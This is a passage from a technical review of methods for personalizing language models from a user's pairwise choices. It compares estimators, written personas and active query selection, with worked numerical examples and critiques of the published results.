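The use of simulated users should have favored the descriptions, because language-to-weights received the same text that told the simulated user what to prefer, whereas a real person's description would leave things out. The method's weakness must therefore be in converting the text into weights. For radiology summaries, the model had to set 29 weights, many of them presumably for overlapping qualities, without seeing how the scores vary. But 100 choices are far more than most people will make for a chatbot, and Shen and colleagues didn't report this comparison for fewer choices. The description may still be the better source for someone who has made five choices.

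### Inferring a written persona

A user's choices can also be turned into a description instead of numbers. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) gives a language model a prompt and two responses and asks it for a persona, a description of a user who would prefer the chosen response. If someone picks a weekly running plan over an encouraging essay about exercise, the model might write that the user is busy and prefers steps they can follow. It could equally write that the user is an experienced runner, so a persona should be based on several choices.

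A user can read a persona, and it can record a preference that no reward dimension covers, such as liking basketball more than tennis. But its sentences don't specify how strong a preference is.

Shen and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a language model turns the user's choices into a list of principles for the system prompt. They gave this prompt to the equal blend of networks from which BPM starts. After 100 choices, this method was slightly ahead of BPM, with 52% of wins for captions and 56% for stories. After 500 choices, BPM led on both tasks, and it was well ahead on radiology summaries throughout. Extra choices make numerical weights more precise, but they may add little to a list of principles that already names the main preferences.

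*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model can use an inferred persona. They had GPT-4 choose responses as each of 50 famous people would, then describe each person from a few of the preferred responses without seeing the name. Adding the description to the prompt of Zephyr, a small open model, did not help. Its responses with the description beat those without it only 45% of the time. They then trained a version of Zephyr on other people's descriptions and choices. With the description, this version's responses beat its own responses without the description 68% of the time and the original model's responses 64% of the time.

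The test had only 100 questions and GPT-4 judged the answers, so the 45% could be chance. Still, the result suggests that a small model may need training before it can use a persona. That training is shared across users, so the model can stay frozen when a new user arrives. PRISM-X also found that prompts helped little with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, but newer models may follow such prompts better.

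A developer can also combine fitted weights with written descriptions of what the user wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed people a few inferences after each choice, such as that they love films with emotional depth, and let them correct these. The corrections served as a starting point for the fitted weights. Rating each inference on a five-step scale improved predictions by 2.3 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Approving or removing inferences improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but did not improve them for films, though people still preferred the resulting film profiles. Users' approval of a profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The corrections helped most when there were few choices to learn from.

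### What a stored profile can reveal

Some weights are sensitive. A high weight on Drift's "conspiracy" or "utilitarian" attribute suggests something about a person's beliefs, rightly or wrongly. Stored comparisons reveal more because they include the prompts, which may mention an illness or a divorce. The choices can also be revealing. WikiPersonas includes questions on which, for example, a liberal and a conservative should prefer different answers, so a record of those choices would amount to a political profile.

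Evidence suggests that a few choices reveal little about a person's background. Tang and colleagues scored each inferred description by counting the words it shared with an accurate one. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.29 against the right person's description and 0.26 against a random person's, and Zephyr's scored 0.23 and 0.22. In Chen and colleagues' study, adding demographics and experience with AI made predictions of people's choices slightly worse, which suggests that a single choice is also weak evidence of background.

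That is limited reassurance, since hints can add up over hundreds of choices. Word overlap is also a crude measure, and current models are much better at these inferences than the models tested. To reduce stereotyping, *Whose Boat Does it Float?* tells its model to avoid protected attributes such as race, but someone with access to the same choices could ask a model for them.

A developer can reduce the risk by storing only the difference vectors and deleting the text. The vectors are enough to refit the weights, but not to score the old responses on a new dimension. The user should also know what the system collects. PRISM-X participants rated methods that ask users for their preferences 74 out of 100 for acceptability on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

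### Which source to use

For a new user, a developer should start from average weights and ask one or two concrete questions, such as whether answers should be shorter or longer. Demographic details are a poor substitute for asking. The user can also add a sentence about anything the questions miss.

An occasional user makes too few choices to determine many weights, so those choices should adjust the preferences the user stated rather than replace them. Five to fifteen comparisons is a reasonable target. Showing the user the resulting profile in plain words lets them correct it early, when corrections help most.

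For a frequent user, the comparisons should gradually become the main evidence, and recent ones should count more if the person's answers change. The system can best use clicks and edits to decide what to ask about. If someone who asked for brevity keeps choosing long answers, the system should ask whether the request still stands before it changes the weight.

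## Estimating the weights from the user's choices

An estimator turns a user's difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) into weights. Since the Bradley-Terry model gives each choice a probability of σ(w · d), good weights make w · d positive for most of the user's choices. After only a few choices, many weight vectors usually meet this condition, and the estimators below differ in which one they pick.

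Suppose a developer scores responses on conciseness and warmth, and a user makes four choices:

| Choice | Difference in conciseness | Difference in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

In choices 1 and 2, the chosen response was better on both qualities, so any positive weights explain them. In choice 3, the user gave up one unit of warmth for two units of conciseness, which suggests that the weight of warmth is less than twice that of conciseness. In choice 4, the user gave up one unit of conciseness for one unit of warmth, which suggests that warmth has the larger weight. Weights fit all four choices if the weight of warmth is between one and two times that of conciseness.

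### Adding up the differences

Drift uses the simplest rule, which adds the difference vectors and rescales the sum to length 1. Here the sum is (4, 3), which has length 5, so the weights are (0.80, 0.60). They give w · d values of 2.2, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.2, so these weights predict the first three choices correctly but not the fourth, even though other weights fit all four.

The miss comes from a shortcut in the derivation. Kim and colleagues start from the Bradley-Terry model and note that σ(w · d) always rises with w · d, so they maximize the sum of the w · d values instead of the probability of the choices. This makes no difference with one comparison, but it does with several, because the same increase in w · d can change a choice's probability a lot or hardly at all. Going from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the probability from 38% to 62%, while going from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3% to 99.8%. Both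 increases count equally in Drift's sum. In the example, choice 3 outweighs choice 4 because it has a larger gap in conciseness.

The rule needs no optimization, works even when there are fewer choices than dimensions, and can take in a new choice by adding it to a running total. But rescaling to length 1 discards information about how consistent the user's choices were. If someone picks at random 100 times, the difference vectors will rarely cancel exactly, and Drift will rescale whatever remains to the same length as the weights of a user with consistent preferences. Both users' weights will then steer the frozen model equally strongly.

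### Logistic regression on the differences

PReF keeps the probabilities. With the dimensions already learned, it finds the weights that maximize

Σ log σ(w · d) − (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The sum is the log-probability of all the user's choices, and the second term is an L2 penalty of strength λ. (Shenfeld and colleagues print a plus sign before the penalty, evidently a slip, since that would favor enormous weights.) This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept. It has a single best solution, at which

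λw = Σ σ(−w · d) d

So the solution is also a sum of difference vectors, each scaled in proportion to the probability the model assigns to the response the user rejected. A choice therefore counts more when the weights predict it poorly.

With λ = 1, the penalty is half the squared length of the weight vector, and the four choices give weights of about (0.61, 0.59). Choices 1 and 2 each count 0.14, choice 3 counts 0.35 and choice 4 counts 0.51. These weights still narrowly mispredict choice 4, giving it a probability of 49%.

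Changing the penalty changes the answer:

| Rule | Conciseness | Warmth | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's sum, scaled to length 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3 of 4 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 3 of 4 |
| Logistic regression, λ = 0.1 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 4 of 4 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty (direction only) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 4 of 4 |

The last row shows only a direction because the weights grow without limit. When some weights predict every choice correctly, the choices are perfectly separable. Doubling those weights always makes the choices more probable, so no finite weights are best. For example, choices 3 and 4 each have a probability of 73% at (2, 3) and 99.995% at (20, 30).

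The same four choices can therefore give either quality the larger weight, depending on the penalty λ. The two weights are equal, at 0.69 each, when λ is about 0.72. Conciseness has the larger weight when λ is higher, and warmth when it is lower. Drift's rule corresponds to the high end of this range. A very heavy penalty keeps the weights near zero, where every choice counts one half, so their direction approaches that of the plain sum.

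A new user's choices are usually perfectly separable. With seven dimensions, almost any seven choices can be fitted perfectly, even if the user made them by tossing a coin. Even 14 coin-toss choices can be fitted perfectly half the time. A developer therefore needs some penalty, but one new user's choices are too few to determine its strength, λ. The sensible approach is to tune λ on many earlier users, choosing the value that best predicts choices left out of the fit.

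### What Drift's test of logistic regression compared

Kim and colleagues report that, with few examples, logistic regression was highly unstable and less accurate than their own rule. They tested a different regression from PReF's, so this result is not direct evidence against PReF. Theirs labels each response separately, 1 if the user chose it and 0 if the user rejected it, and predicts the label from that response's scores.

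Labeling each response separately loses the information about which responses were compared. Suppose a user likes brevity. For one prompt, they choose a response with a conciseness score of 0.9 over one with 0.8, and for another, they choose 0.3 over 0.1. A regression on single responses must treat 0.3 as good and 0.8 as bad, whereas the differences, 0.1 and 0.2, are both positive. Kim and colleagues explain the instability in much the same way, saying that preferences are relative and a response that wins one comparison could lose another. Their result, shown for a single PRISM user, supports using differences but doesn't show that summing them works better than logistic regression on them.

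### Updating after each choice

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) runs the same regression while the user is interacting with the system. It first trains a set of specialized models, each for a different preference. A response's score under each specialized model is proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under that model and its probability under the original model. When the user makes choices, Spectral Souping fits one weight per specialized model by logistic regression on the differences in these scores, and uses the weights to combine the models' logits. Drift computes its scores from similar log-ratios, but by changing a prompt instead of training a model.

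Chow and colleagues leave the update itself to standard methods for convex problems. The simplest is a gradient step after each choice:

w ← w + η σ(−w · d) d

The step size η sets how far the weights move, and a surprising choice moves them further than an expected one. Starting from zero with η = 0.5, the four example choices give (0.63, 0.68), with warmth weighted more heavily. The same choices in reverse order give (0.81, 0.43). A single pass favors the most recent choices, which may help if the user's tastes are changing but otherwise adds noise. For a few dozen choices and a few dimensions, refitting from all stored differences takes very little computation and doesn't depend on the order.

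Chow and colleagues tested Spectral Souping on five simulated users in each of three settings. On average, it reached 83% of the performance of a model trained directly on the user's feedback when answering general chatbot prompts, 88% when writing prompts for an image generator and 72% when coaching users on sleep. These figures measure the combined models' output, not the accuracy of the weights. Performance dropped sharply with fewer than seven specialized models for the chatbot prompts and fewer than 13 for sleep coaching.

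### Averaging over plausible weights

Logistic regression returns one set of weights, even when very different sets explain the choices almost as well. BPM, the method of Shen and colleagues, averages over them. It works in four steps:

1. Standardize each reward, subtract the rejected response's scores from the chosen one's, and divide the difference vector by its largest entry in absolute value.
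2. Start from a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over weights that are nonnegative and add up to one. The prior treats all dimensions alike, so each has the same expected weight.
3. Update the prior with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(w · d / τ). The temperature τ says how noisy the user's choices are, and BPM estimates it together with the weights.
4. Draw many samples from the resulting posterior distribution and take their mean.

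BPM's weights must add up to one, so they can express only the relative importance of the dimensions. The temperature τ represents how consistently the user chooses, as the length of w does in PReF, and a lower τ means more consistent choices.

Dividing by the largest entry can change the estimated weights substantially. In the example, the difference vectors become (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 1). The first three are halved and the fourth is unchanged. Their sum is (1.5, 2), which points toward (0.60, 0.80), so the two weights are swapped relative to Drift's answer. One argument for rescaling is that it stops a few responses with extreme scores from dominating the estimate. However, under the Bradley-Terry model the size of a gap is informative. Choosing a slightly longer response is weaker evidence about a user's preferences than choosing one three times as long, and after rescaling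 the two choices can look identical.

With a uniform prior over the weights and τ fixed at 2, the middle of BPM's prior for τ, the posterior mean after the four choices is about (0.49, 0.51). BPM's estimate therefore stays close to equal weights, which is reasonable because the four choices provide little evidence.

Cautious weight estimates can make the output worse. Shen and colleagues also compared BPM with other estimators for blending the same specialized networks. The table shows BPM's share of wins with simulated users after 100 choices, again excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

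| BPM against | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, then softmax | 74.9% | 72.1% | 57.3% |
| Most probable weights under BPM's posterior | 28.9% | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, without a prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Spectral Souping's estimator, adapted | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |

Maximum likelihood beat BPM on all three tasks and was still slightly ahead after 500 choices. This is probably because, with 16 to 29 rewards, the posterior mean stays close to equal weights and produces a blend that isn't very distinctive. The adapted version of Spectral Souping did best. It allows negative weights, so it can act on a user's dislikes, but it also merged the networks slightly differently, which may account for part of its lead.

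The first row gives little information about PReF, although the regression is the same, because PReF uses its fitted weights directly. Shen and colleagues passed theirs through a softmax to turn them into shares that add up to one, and this flattens small differences. It would turn (0.61, 0.59) into (0.505, 0.495).

BPM still has the advantage that its posterior also describes how uncertain the weights are, which these comparisons don't capture. With as few as 10 choices, BPM's output beat an equal blend of the networks on all three tasks.

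### Reweighting ready-made reward models

Another way to avoid extreme weights is to choose among complete reward functions instead of estimating how much each quality counts. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HyRe. HyRe attaches 100 small output layers, or heads, to one reward model, and each head gives its own reward for a response. All the heads learn from the same pooled comparisons, with no record of who made them. During training, HyRe adds a fixed random network to each head's output to keep the heads from becoming identical. The trained heads agree on most of the training data but disagree where the data is ambiguous.

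When a new user makes a few choices, HyRe counts how many of them each head gets wrong and sets

weight of head k ∝ exp(−number of errors)

Each error divides a head's weight by about 2.7. Suppose there were only three heads: one rewards only conciseness, one rewards only warmth, and one rewards both but counts warmth 1.5 times as much as conciseness. Of the four example choices, the conciseness head gets choice 4 wrong, the warmth head gets choice 3 wrong, and the mixed head gets all four right. Their weights become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. No head's weight can grow without limit, and a single odd choice can't eliminate a good head.

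The second property explains why HyRe counts errors, whereas a standard Bayesian update uses probabilities. If a head gave a user's actual choice a probability of 0.1%, a standard update would divide the head's weight by 1,000, but HyRe would divide it by only 2.7. On a test of whether the reward model prefers responses that refuse harmful requests, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with log-probabilities. With a single example, log-probabilities did slightly better.

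Lee and colleagues describe HyRe as working with one to five examples. Results for the larger of their two models support that, though the gains are small. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, rose from 94.0% with equal weights to 94.3% with one example per test set and 94.7% with five. The smaller model got worse with one example and only returned to about its original accuracy with five. It scored 88.4% before they added the heads, 87.1% with equally weighted heads, 86.5% with one example, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten.

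These results are also better evidence about adapting to tasks than to people. The 32 targets in the study are mostly datasets that represent some aspect of preference, such as correct reasoning or appropriate refusals, and the examples for each target usually agree with each other. A person's choices are noisier. HyRe is also limited to what its heads already represent. After reweighting toward harmlessness, it reached 57.7% accuracy on a set of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on that kind of data. However, it adds less than 1% to the computation required to run the reward model, and it needs neither named dimensions nor data about individual users.

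### Starting from other users

An L2 penalty pulls the weights toward zero, and BPM's prior pulls them toward equality, but neither zero nor equal weights are a good guess about a person's preferences. If a developer has data from earlier users, the L2 penalty can instead pull the weights toward those users' average.

Suppose earlier users had an average weight of 0 on conciseness and 1 on warmth. Penalizing half the squared distance from (0, 1) changes the estimate for the four example choices to (0.69, 1.13). Warmth now has a clearly larger weight than conciseness, and the weights fit all four choices. As the user makes more choices, the earlier users' average matters less. We can refine the penalty by also learning how much users vary. If earlier users all wanted some warmth but differed widely on conciseness, the penalty should be stronger for deviations from the average warmth weight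 than from the average conciseness weight.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) builds such a prior while a system is running. Its method, CODuel, picks two of six tutoring styles for each question and shows the student an answer in each style. After every finished session, it refits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to all previous students' choices, so that each component describes a recurring pattern of preferences. The estimate for a new student starts from the whole mixture. Each choice then updates the weights within every component and raises the probability of the components that predicted it. One broad component, kept for students unlike any before, retains at least 20/(20 + n) of the prior after n students, which is half after 20 students and about 6% after 300.

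The tests simulated 350 students per group, each asking 24 questions. Puech and colleagues measured how far the two displayed answers fell short of the best two available for that student. Compared with showing random pairs, CODuel removed 44 to 48% of this shortfall, while a version without sharing, which learned each student from scratch, removed 27 to 30%. CODuel's advantage over that version grew as data accumulated, from a shortfall about 15% smaller over the first quarter of the students to one 27 to 31% smaller over the last quarter.

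Borrowing from other users can also hurt. For one group, two older methods that pull each new student toward the population average removed only 23% of the shortfall, less than learning from scratch did. CODuel therefore tests its prior on completed sessions and uses it only while it predicts choices better than learning from scratch. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, CODuel without this check had a 13% larger shortfall than learning from scratch. With the check, the prior did no measurable harm.

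Most developers may not need the mixture. A single Gaussian did just as well in the tutoring tests, as long as it included how widely students vary. That amounts to logistic regression with a better-informed penalty, which is easy to add to a system like PReF. However, a language model played all the students, and real people may share less structure.

Other methods train a neural network to infer preferences directly from choices. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in 2024, uses an encoder that maps a user's choices to a distribution over a short list of hidden numbers, which the reward model takes as an extra input. The encoder's training on other users affects how it maps a new user's choices. The hidden numbers don't correspond to separate reward dimensions, so they can't be read as weights.

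VRF, the method of *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combines an encoder with reward factorization. It turns each choice into a Gaussian distribution over positions in a shared space of preferences, then combines these distributions, giving more influence to the more certain ones. If one choice gives a mean of 1 with a variance of 0.25 and another gives a mean of 0 with a variance of 1, the combined distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2. The space also contains a fixed number of reference points, which are learned from all users. Each point is tied to one reward dimension, and the closer a user is to the point, the more weight that dimension gets.

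During training, VRF also makes less confident predictions when the dimensions disagree about a pair. If the weighted difference in reward is 2 and all the dimensions with any weight agree, the predicted probability is 88%. If they disagree with a variance of 4, it is 78%. VRF estimates a new user's weights in one pass through the encoder. This takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the responses, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run an optimization for each user. The difference is too small for a single user to notice, but it matters to a company with millions of users.

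### How well a few choices predict the next one

Drift's best-known result is 70% accuracy for one PRISM participant, from 50 examples. The paper inconsistently reports more than 50 pairs for each such participant in one place and at most 50 in another, so there can't have been many choices left for testing. With 20 test choices, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points.

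Kim and colleagues also tested six PRISM participants with 10 to 40 examples each. Drift predicted their choices clearly better than chance, while ordinary reward models trained on the same examples did little better than guessing. For comparison, GPT-4 predicted PRISM participants' choices with about 57% accuracy from their written introductions and stated preferences. In the larger test, which used simulated personas with thousands of choices each, Drift did better with 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did with 500, and it improved little after about 100. A rule that only adds up difference vectors should level off early, since more data can't correct the error in its shortcut.

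Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with VPL and with PAL, a method that represents users as ideal points. They used simulated users who each preferred two traits, such as brevity or formality.

| Choices from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

It isn't clear what these percentages measure. The paper calls them win rates against the original model's responses in the table's caption, but AUC-ROC in the text. AUC-ROC here is the probability that the method ranks a random pair in which the user preferred the first response above a random pair in which they preferred the second. Chance level is 50% on either measure, and the methods rank in the same order, but the numbers aren't comparable with accuracies from other studies. VPL does as well as PReF after five choices but stops improving after ten. An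 encoder starts with more prior knowledge, which helps with the first few choices, but a regression keeps improving as the user makes more.

The VRF study reran several of these methods on users whose choices had not been used in training. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly on three datasets. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, while the other two datasets contain real people's choices.

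| Method | PersonalLLM (most diverse users) | Reddit summaries (larger training set) | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

PReF reached 94.4% on PersonalLLM for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users, well below the shared model. Its dimensions presumably fit the training users too closely. With between one and nine choices from each new PRISM user, VRF was the most accurate at every number tested. Its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single choice, when information from other users should help most.

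For real people, though, the gains are small. VRF beats a single reward model for everyone by 1.4 points on PRISM and 2 points on the Reddit summaries, and VPL is worse than no personalization. LoRe reached 71% on PRISM in its own test, 11 points higher than in the VRF study. The two studies split the data differently, but LoRe also started its scoring from an existing reward model, while the VRF study trained a small language model on PRISM's limited data. The 11-point gap is several times larger than any gap between estimators in the PRISM column, so a developer with time to improve only one part of the system should probably improve the scores rather than the rule that weighs them.

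## Choosing which comparison to ask next

The accuracy of the weights also depends on which pairs the user compares. The user has to read two responses for every comparison, and random pairs waste much of that effort. In choice 1 of the running example, the chosen response was both more concise and warmer, so the choice revealed almost nothing about how the user trades one quality against the other. In other random pairs, the two responses are nearly identical, so the choice is close to a coin toss. Others repeat a trade-off that earlier choices have already settled.

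Active query selection uses the user's earlier choices to pick the next pair of responses to compare. In PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with simulated users, 15 pairs selected this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

### The least certain direction

PReF looks for the pair whose predicted difference in reward could be most wrong. After each choice, it refits the weights ŵ by regularized logistic regression and computes the curvature matrix

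H = Σ σ′(ŵ · d) d dᵀ + λI

The matrix H describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from ŵ. Each past comparison adds the products of its score differences, so H is large in directions where the responses the user compared were different. The factor σ′ is 0.25 when the model gives each response a 50% chance and falls to about 0.05 at 95%, because a predictable choice provides little information. The last term comes from the L2 penalty.

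The weights that are still plausible form an ellipse around ŵ that is narrow in the directions where H is large. If the true weights lie in this ellipse, the predicted difference in reward for a new pair with difference vector d can be wrong by at most a constant times √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d). PReF can ignore the constant because it is the same for every pair. Among difference vectors of equal length, the possible error is largest along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue, where the user's choices constrain the weights least.

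For the four example choices, with the weights still at zero and λ = 1, every σ′ is 0.25. Adding up the products gives

H = 0.25 × [[10, 1], [1, 7]] + [[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[3.5, 0.25], [0.25, 2.75]]

The entry for conciseness (3.5) is larger than the one for warmth (2.75) because the earlier pairs differed more in conciseness. The least certain direction is about (−0.29, 0.96), so the next pair should differ mainly in warmth. Using the fitted weights (0.61, 0.59) instead of zero changes the direction to (0.28, 0.96), which is still mostly warmth. The gain is modest with only two dimensions, since the possible error in the least certain direction is just 16% larger than in the most certain one.

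PReF then generates the pair by steering the frozen model toward half of this vector for one response and toward minus half for the other. In this example, one response is warm and slightly wordy, and the other is cool and slightly terse. A developer who can't steer the model this precisely can generate many responses and pick the two whose difference is closest to the vector.

It is not clear how much of PReF's gain would carry over to real people. Shenfeld and colleagues gave 28 volunteers 15 chosen questions each, but they did not estimate any volunteer's weights from random questions for comparison. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when training language models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons. It tested only one selection strategy, and training a whole model is very different from estimating six weights. However, one of its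 explanations is that the pool of candidate responses was already rich, and a varied pool could make random questions more competitive for personalization too.

### Uncertainty that affects the output

PReF's rule considers how uncertain a predicted reward difference is, but not whether an error would change which response is predicted to be better. Suppose the fitted weights are (0.61, 0.59) and the rule has to choose between two existing pairs. For a pair with d = (2, 2), the predicted reward difference is 2.4, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. For a pair with d = (−1, 1), it is −0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The rule picks the first pair because its standard deviation is larger, even though the fitted weights already give the better response a 92% chance of being preferred. The second pair would show which quality the user values more.

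Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make this criticism of classical experimental designs, which consider only the width of each confidence interval. They want to predict the winner of every pair in a collection, so they need to know whether each interval includes zero. Their criterion divides the width by the size of the predicted difference, which gives about 0.8 for (2, 2) and 44 for (−1, 1). They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets, although they aimed to learn a shared reward model rather than one user's weights.

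Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue more broadly that a question should reduce uncertainty about behavior. Very different weights can lead to the same output. For example, if a system picks the highest-scoring of several responses, it picks the same one when all the weights are doubled, so questions about their overall size don't help it choose.

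Overlapping dimensions cause a similar problem. Helpfulness and correctness nearly always go together in HelpSteer2, so their relative weight stays uncertain, and PReF's rule would tend to select contrived pairs to measure it. But the frozen model rarely has to trade one for the other. Targeting uncertain weights leads to questions about qualities in which responses seldom differ, and those weights usually have the least effect on what the user reads.

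Ellis and colleagues instead measure how similarly two sets of weights behave, such as how often they predict the same winner on a list of representative pairs. They draw many plausible sets of weights. For each possible question, they work out how each answer would change the probabilities of these sets, and then how similarly two sets drawn from the updated distribution would behave. They choose the question that gives the highest similarity on average across its possible answers. The representative pairs should come from the tasks the person will use the system for, even if the questions come from elsewhere.

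The researchers tested this on Reddit comments, with 50 random sets of weights on 11 features such as readability, sentiment and relevance. Simulated users compared comments from a forum for veterinary questions, and they checked the resulting rewards on a philosophy forum. Rewards learned with two versions of their criterion transferred better than those learned with a standard method that reduces uncertainty in the weights. The version designed to predict choices eventually did best even on the measure that the other version was designed to improve. So matching the criterion exactly to the final test may matter less than using pairs from the right tasks.

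### Eliminating responses from a pool

If the goal is one good response to one prompt, most of what the weights could reveal is irrelevant. UserAlign, the method of Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, generates a fixed pool of responses and asks only what it needs to find the best one:

1. Estimate the weights from the choices so far and take the response that scores highest under them.
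2. Among all the weights that are still plausible, find the response that could beat this favorite by the most.
3. Stop if even that advantage is below a threshold. Otherwise, ask the user to compare the two.
4. Discard every set of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice, and repeat.

The last step assumes that the user's answers contain no errors, which makes elimination fast. In the running example, the four choices leave only weights that make warmth one to two times as important as conciseness. With any of these weights, the user would pick the warmer response in PReF's next pair, (−0.29, 0.96), so the answer would eliminate nothing. A pair such as (−3, 2) would be better, because the answer would show whether warmth is more or less than 1.5 times as important as conciseness. If the answers are noisy, though, PReF's question still helps show how strongly the user values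 warmth.

However, one mistaken answer removes the true weights. If a user who prefers conciseness picked the wrong response in choice 4, no later answer could bring the right weights back. If the answers contradict each other so that no weights remain, UserAlign falls back on its single best estimate. No response can beat the favorite under that estimate, so UserAlign stops asking questions, even though the contradiction shows that the answers are unreliable. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption for short sessions on one task, where they argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences.

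They tested UserAlign with 960 people recruited online, which makes it the best evidence here that chosen questions help real users. Each person answered a fixed number of questions, and then compared the selected response with the model's default. Half of them followed their own tastes, with these results:

| Task | Questions answered | Win rate, UserAlign's questions | Win rate, random questions |
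|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so any single gap in the table could be due to chance. The gaps were larger when participants played an assigned persona: 10.9 points for food after 10 questions and 8.5 for images after 20. A persona probably makes people's answers more consistent, and UserAlign assumes consistent answers. A response picked at random from the pool won only about 44% of the time for food, so even random questions were far better than none.

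But this is a lot of work for a single answer. The sessions took 7.5 minutes on average, and UserAlign starts again with each new prompt. A knockout tournament would find the best of 20 responses in 19 comparisons without estimating any weights. Unless it can reuse earlier choices, UserAlign seems best suited to text the user will keep, such as a cover letter.

### Learning while the user works

The system can also collect comparisons on prompts the user would have sent anyway. Both responses then have to be useful, so it can't show a terrible one just because it would be informative. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang et al., ICML 2026) writes two responses to each prompt side by side. One follows the current estimate of the user's reward, and the other also explores.

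At each step, T-POP collects the 40 tokens that the frozen model finds most probable after each of the two partial responses. For the response that follows the current estimate, it picks the token with the highest

score = p_frozen(token) + ω · r(text so far + token)

Here r is a neural network with one small hidden layer that takes a numerical representation of the text as input, and ω is the guidance strength. The exploring response uses the same score plus a bonus, ω · ν · u(token), where u measures the uncertainty in the network's estimate of the reward difference between the two partial responses. The term u is the neural-network counterpart of PReF's √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), with the network's gradients (how its output changes with each parameter) replacing the scores φ.

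Suppose ω is 1 and ν is 0.5, as in the study. At the start of a reply, "Sure" has a probability of 0.50 and a reward of 0.10, while "Use" has 0.20 and 0.35. Adding probability and reward gives scores of 0.60 and 0.55, so the first response begins with "Sure." Repeating that word in the exploring response would add no new information, so its bonus is zero and its total stays at 0.60. If the uncertainty for "Use" is 0.4, its bonus is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and its total is 0.75, so the exploring response begins with "Use."

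When both responses are complete, the user picks one. T-POP then retrains the network on all the choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry probability with an L2 penalty. Retraining can happen in the background while the user continues. Once the developer decides that the network has learned enough, T-POP stops generating the exploring response. T-POP has no separate reward dimensions, so the user has no weights to read or adjust.

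GPT-4o simulated the user and was instructed to prefer creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, scored the answers from three frozen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, T-POP scored 14.7% higher than AMULET, a decoding method that receives the preference in words. T-POP scored 28.0% higher with Qwen2 and 19.9% higher with Mistral, but the two methods were practically tied with Llama 3.1, at 0.535 and 0.533.

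In one test with Llama and a user who preferred concise answers, the unmodified model scored 0.39, and a prompt stating the preference raised this to 0.44. T-POP scored 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end, compared with 0.67 for AMULET, which is given the preference. Across the models, scores leveled off after 40 to 60 choices. T-POP can therefore roughly match AMULET by inferring the preference from choices, which is useful mainly when the user can't state it. T-POP takes 23 seconds per prompt, compared with 11 for AMULET.

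The bonus seems to matter, since the score after 20 choices was 0.64 with it but only 0.51 when Qu and colleagues sampled the second response at random from the frozen model. A different bonus, for tokens the frozen model was uncertain about, gave a score of 0.53. The model may give two synonyms similar probabilities, but the user's choice between them would reveal little.

The tests with wrong answers are harder to interpret. Reversing 37 of 100 choices lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which Qu and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But the score was still 0.610 with 49 reversed, when the choices were effectively random, and 0.493 with 89 reversed, when most of them indicated the opposite preference. An untrained network scored 0.451. Much of the improvement may therefore come from something other than the user's preference, such as a general quality that ArmoRM also rewards.

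### Comparing whole personas

A system can also choose between written personas to put in the prompt, which works even when the developer can't see the model's token probabilities. CODuel, Puech and colleagues' tutoring method, picks from six styles this way. ID-TAP, from *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, October 2026), picks from 400 personas that a language model writes from the user's history.

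For each prompt, ID-TAP runs ten rounds of comparisons. A neural network picks the persona it currently expects to be best, the champion. The challenger is the persona with the lowest value of

(expected loss compared with the champion)² / expected reduction in uncertainty

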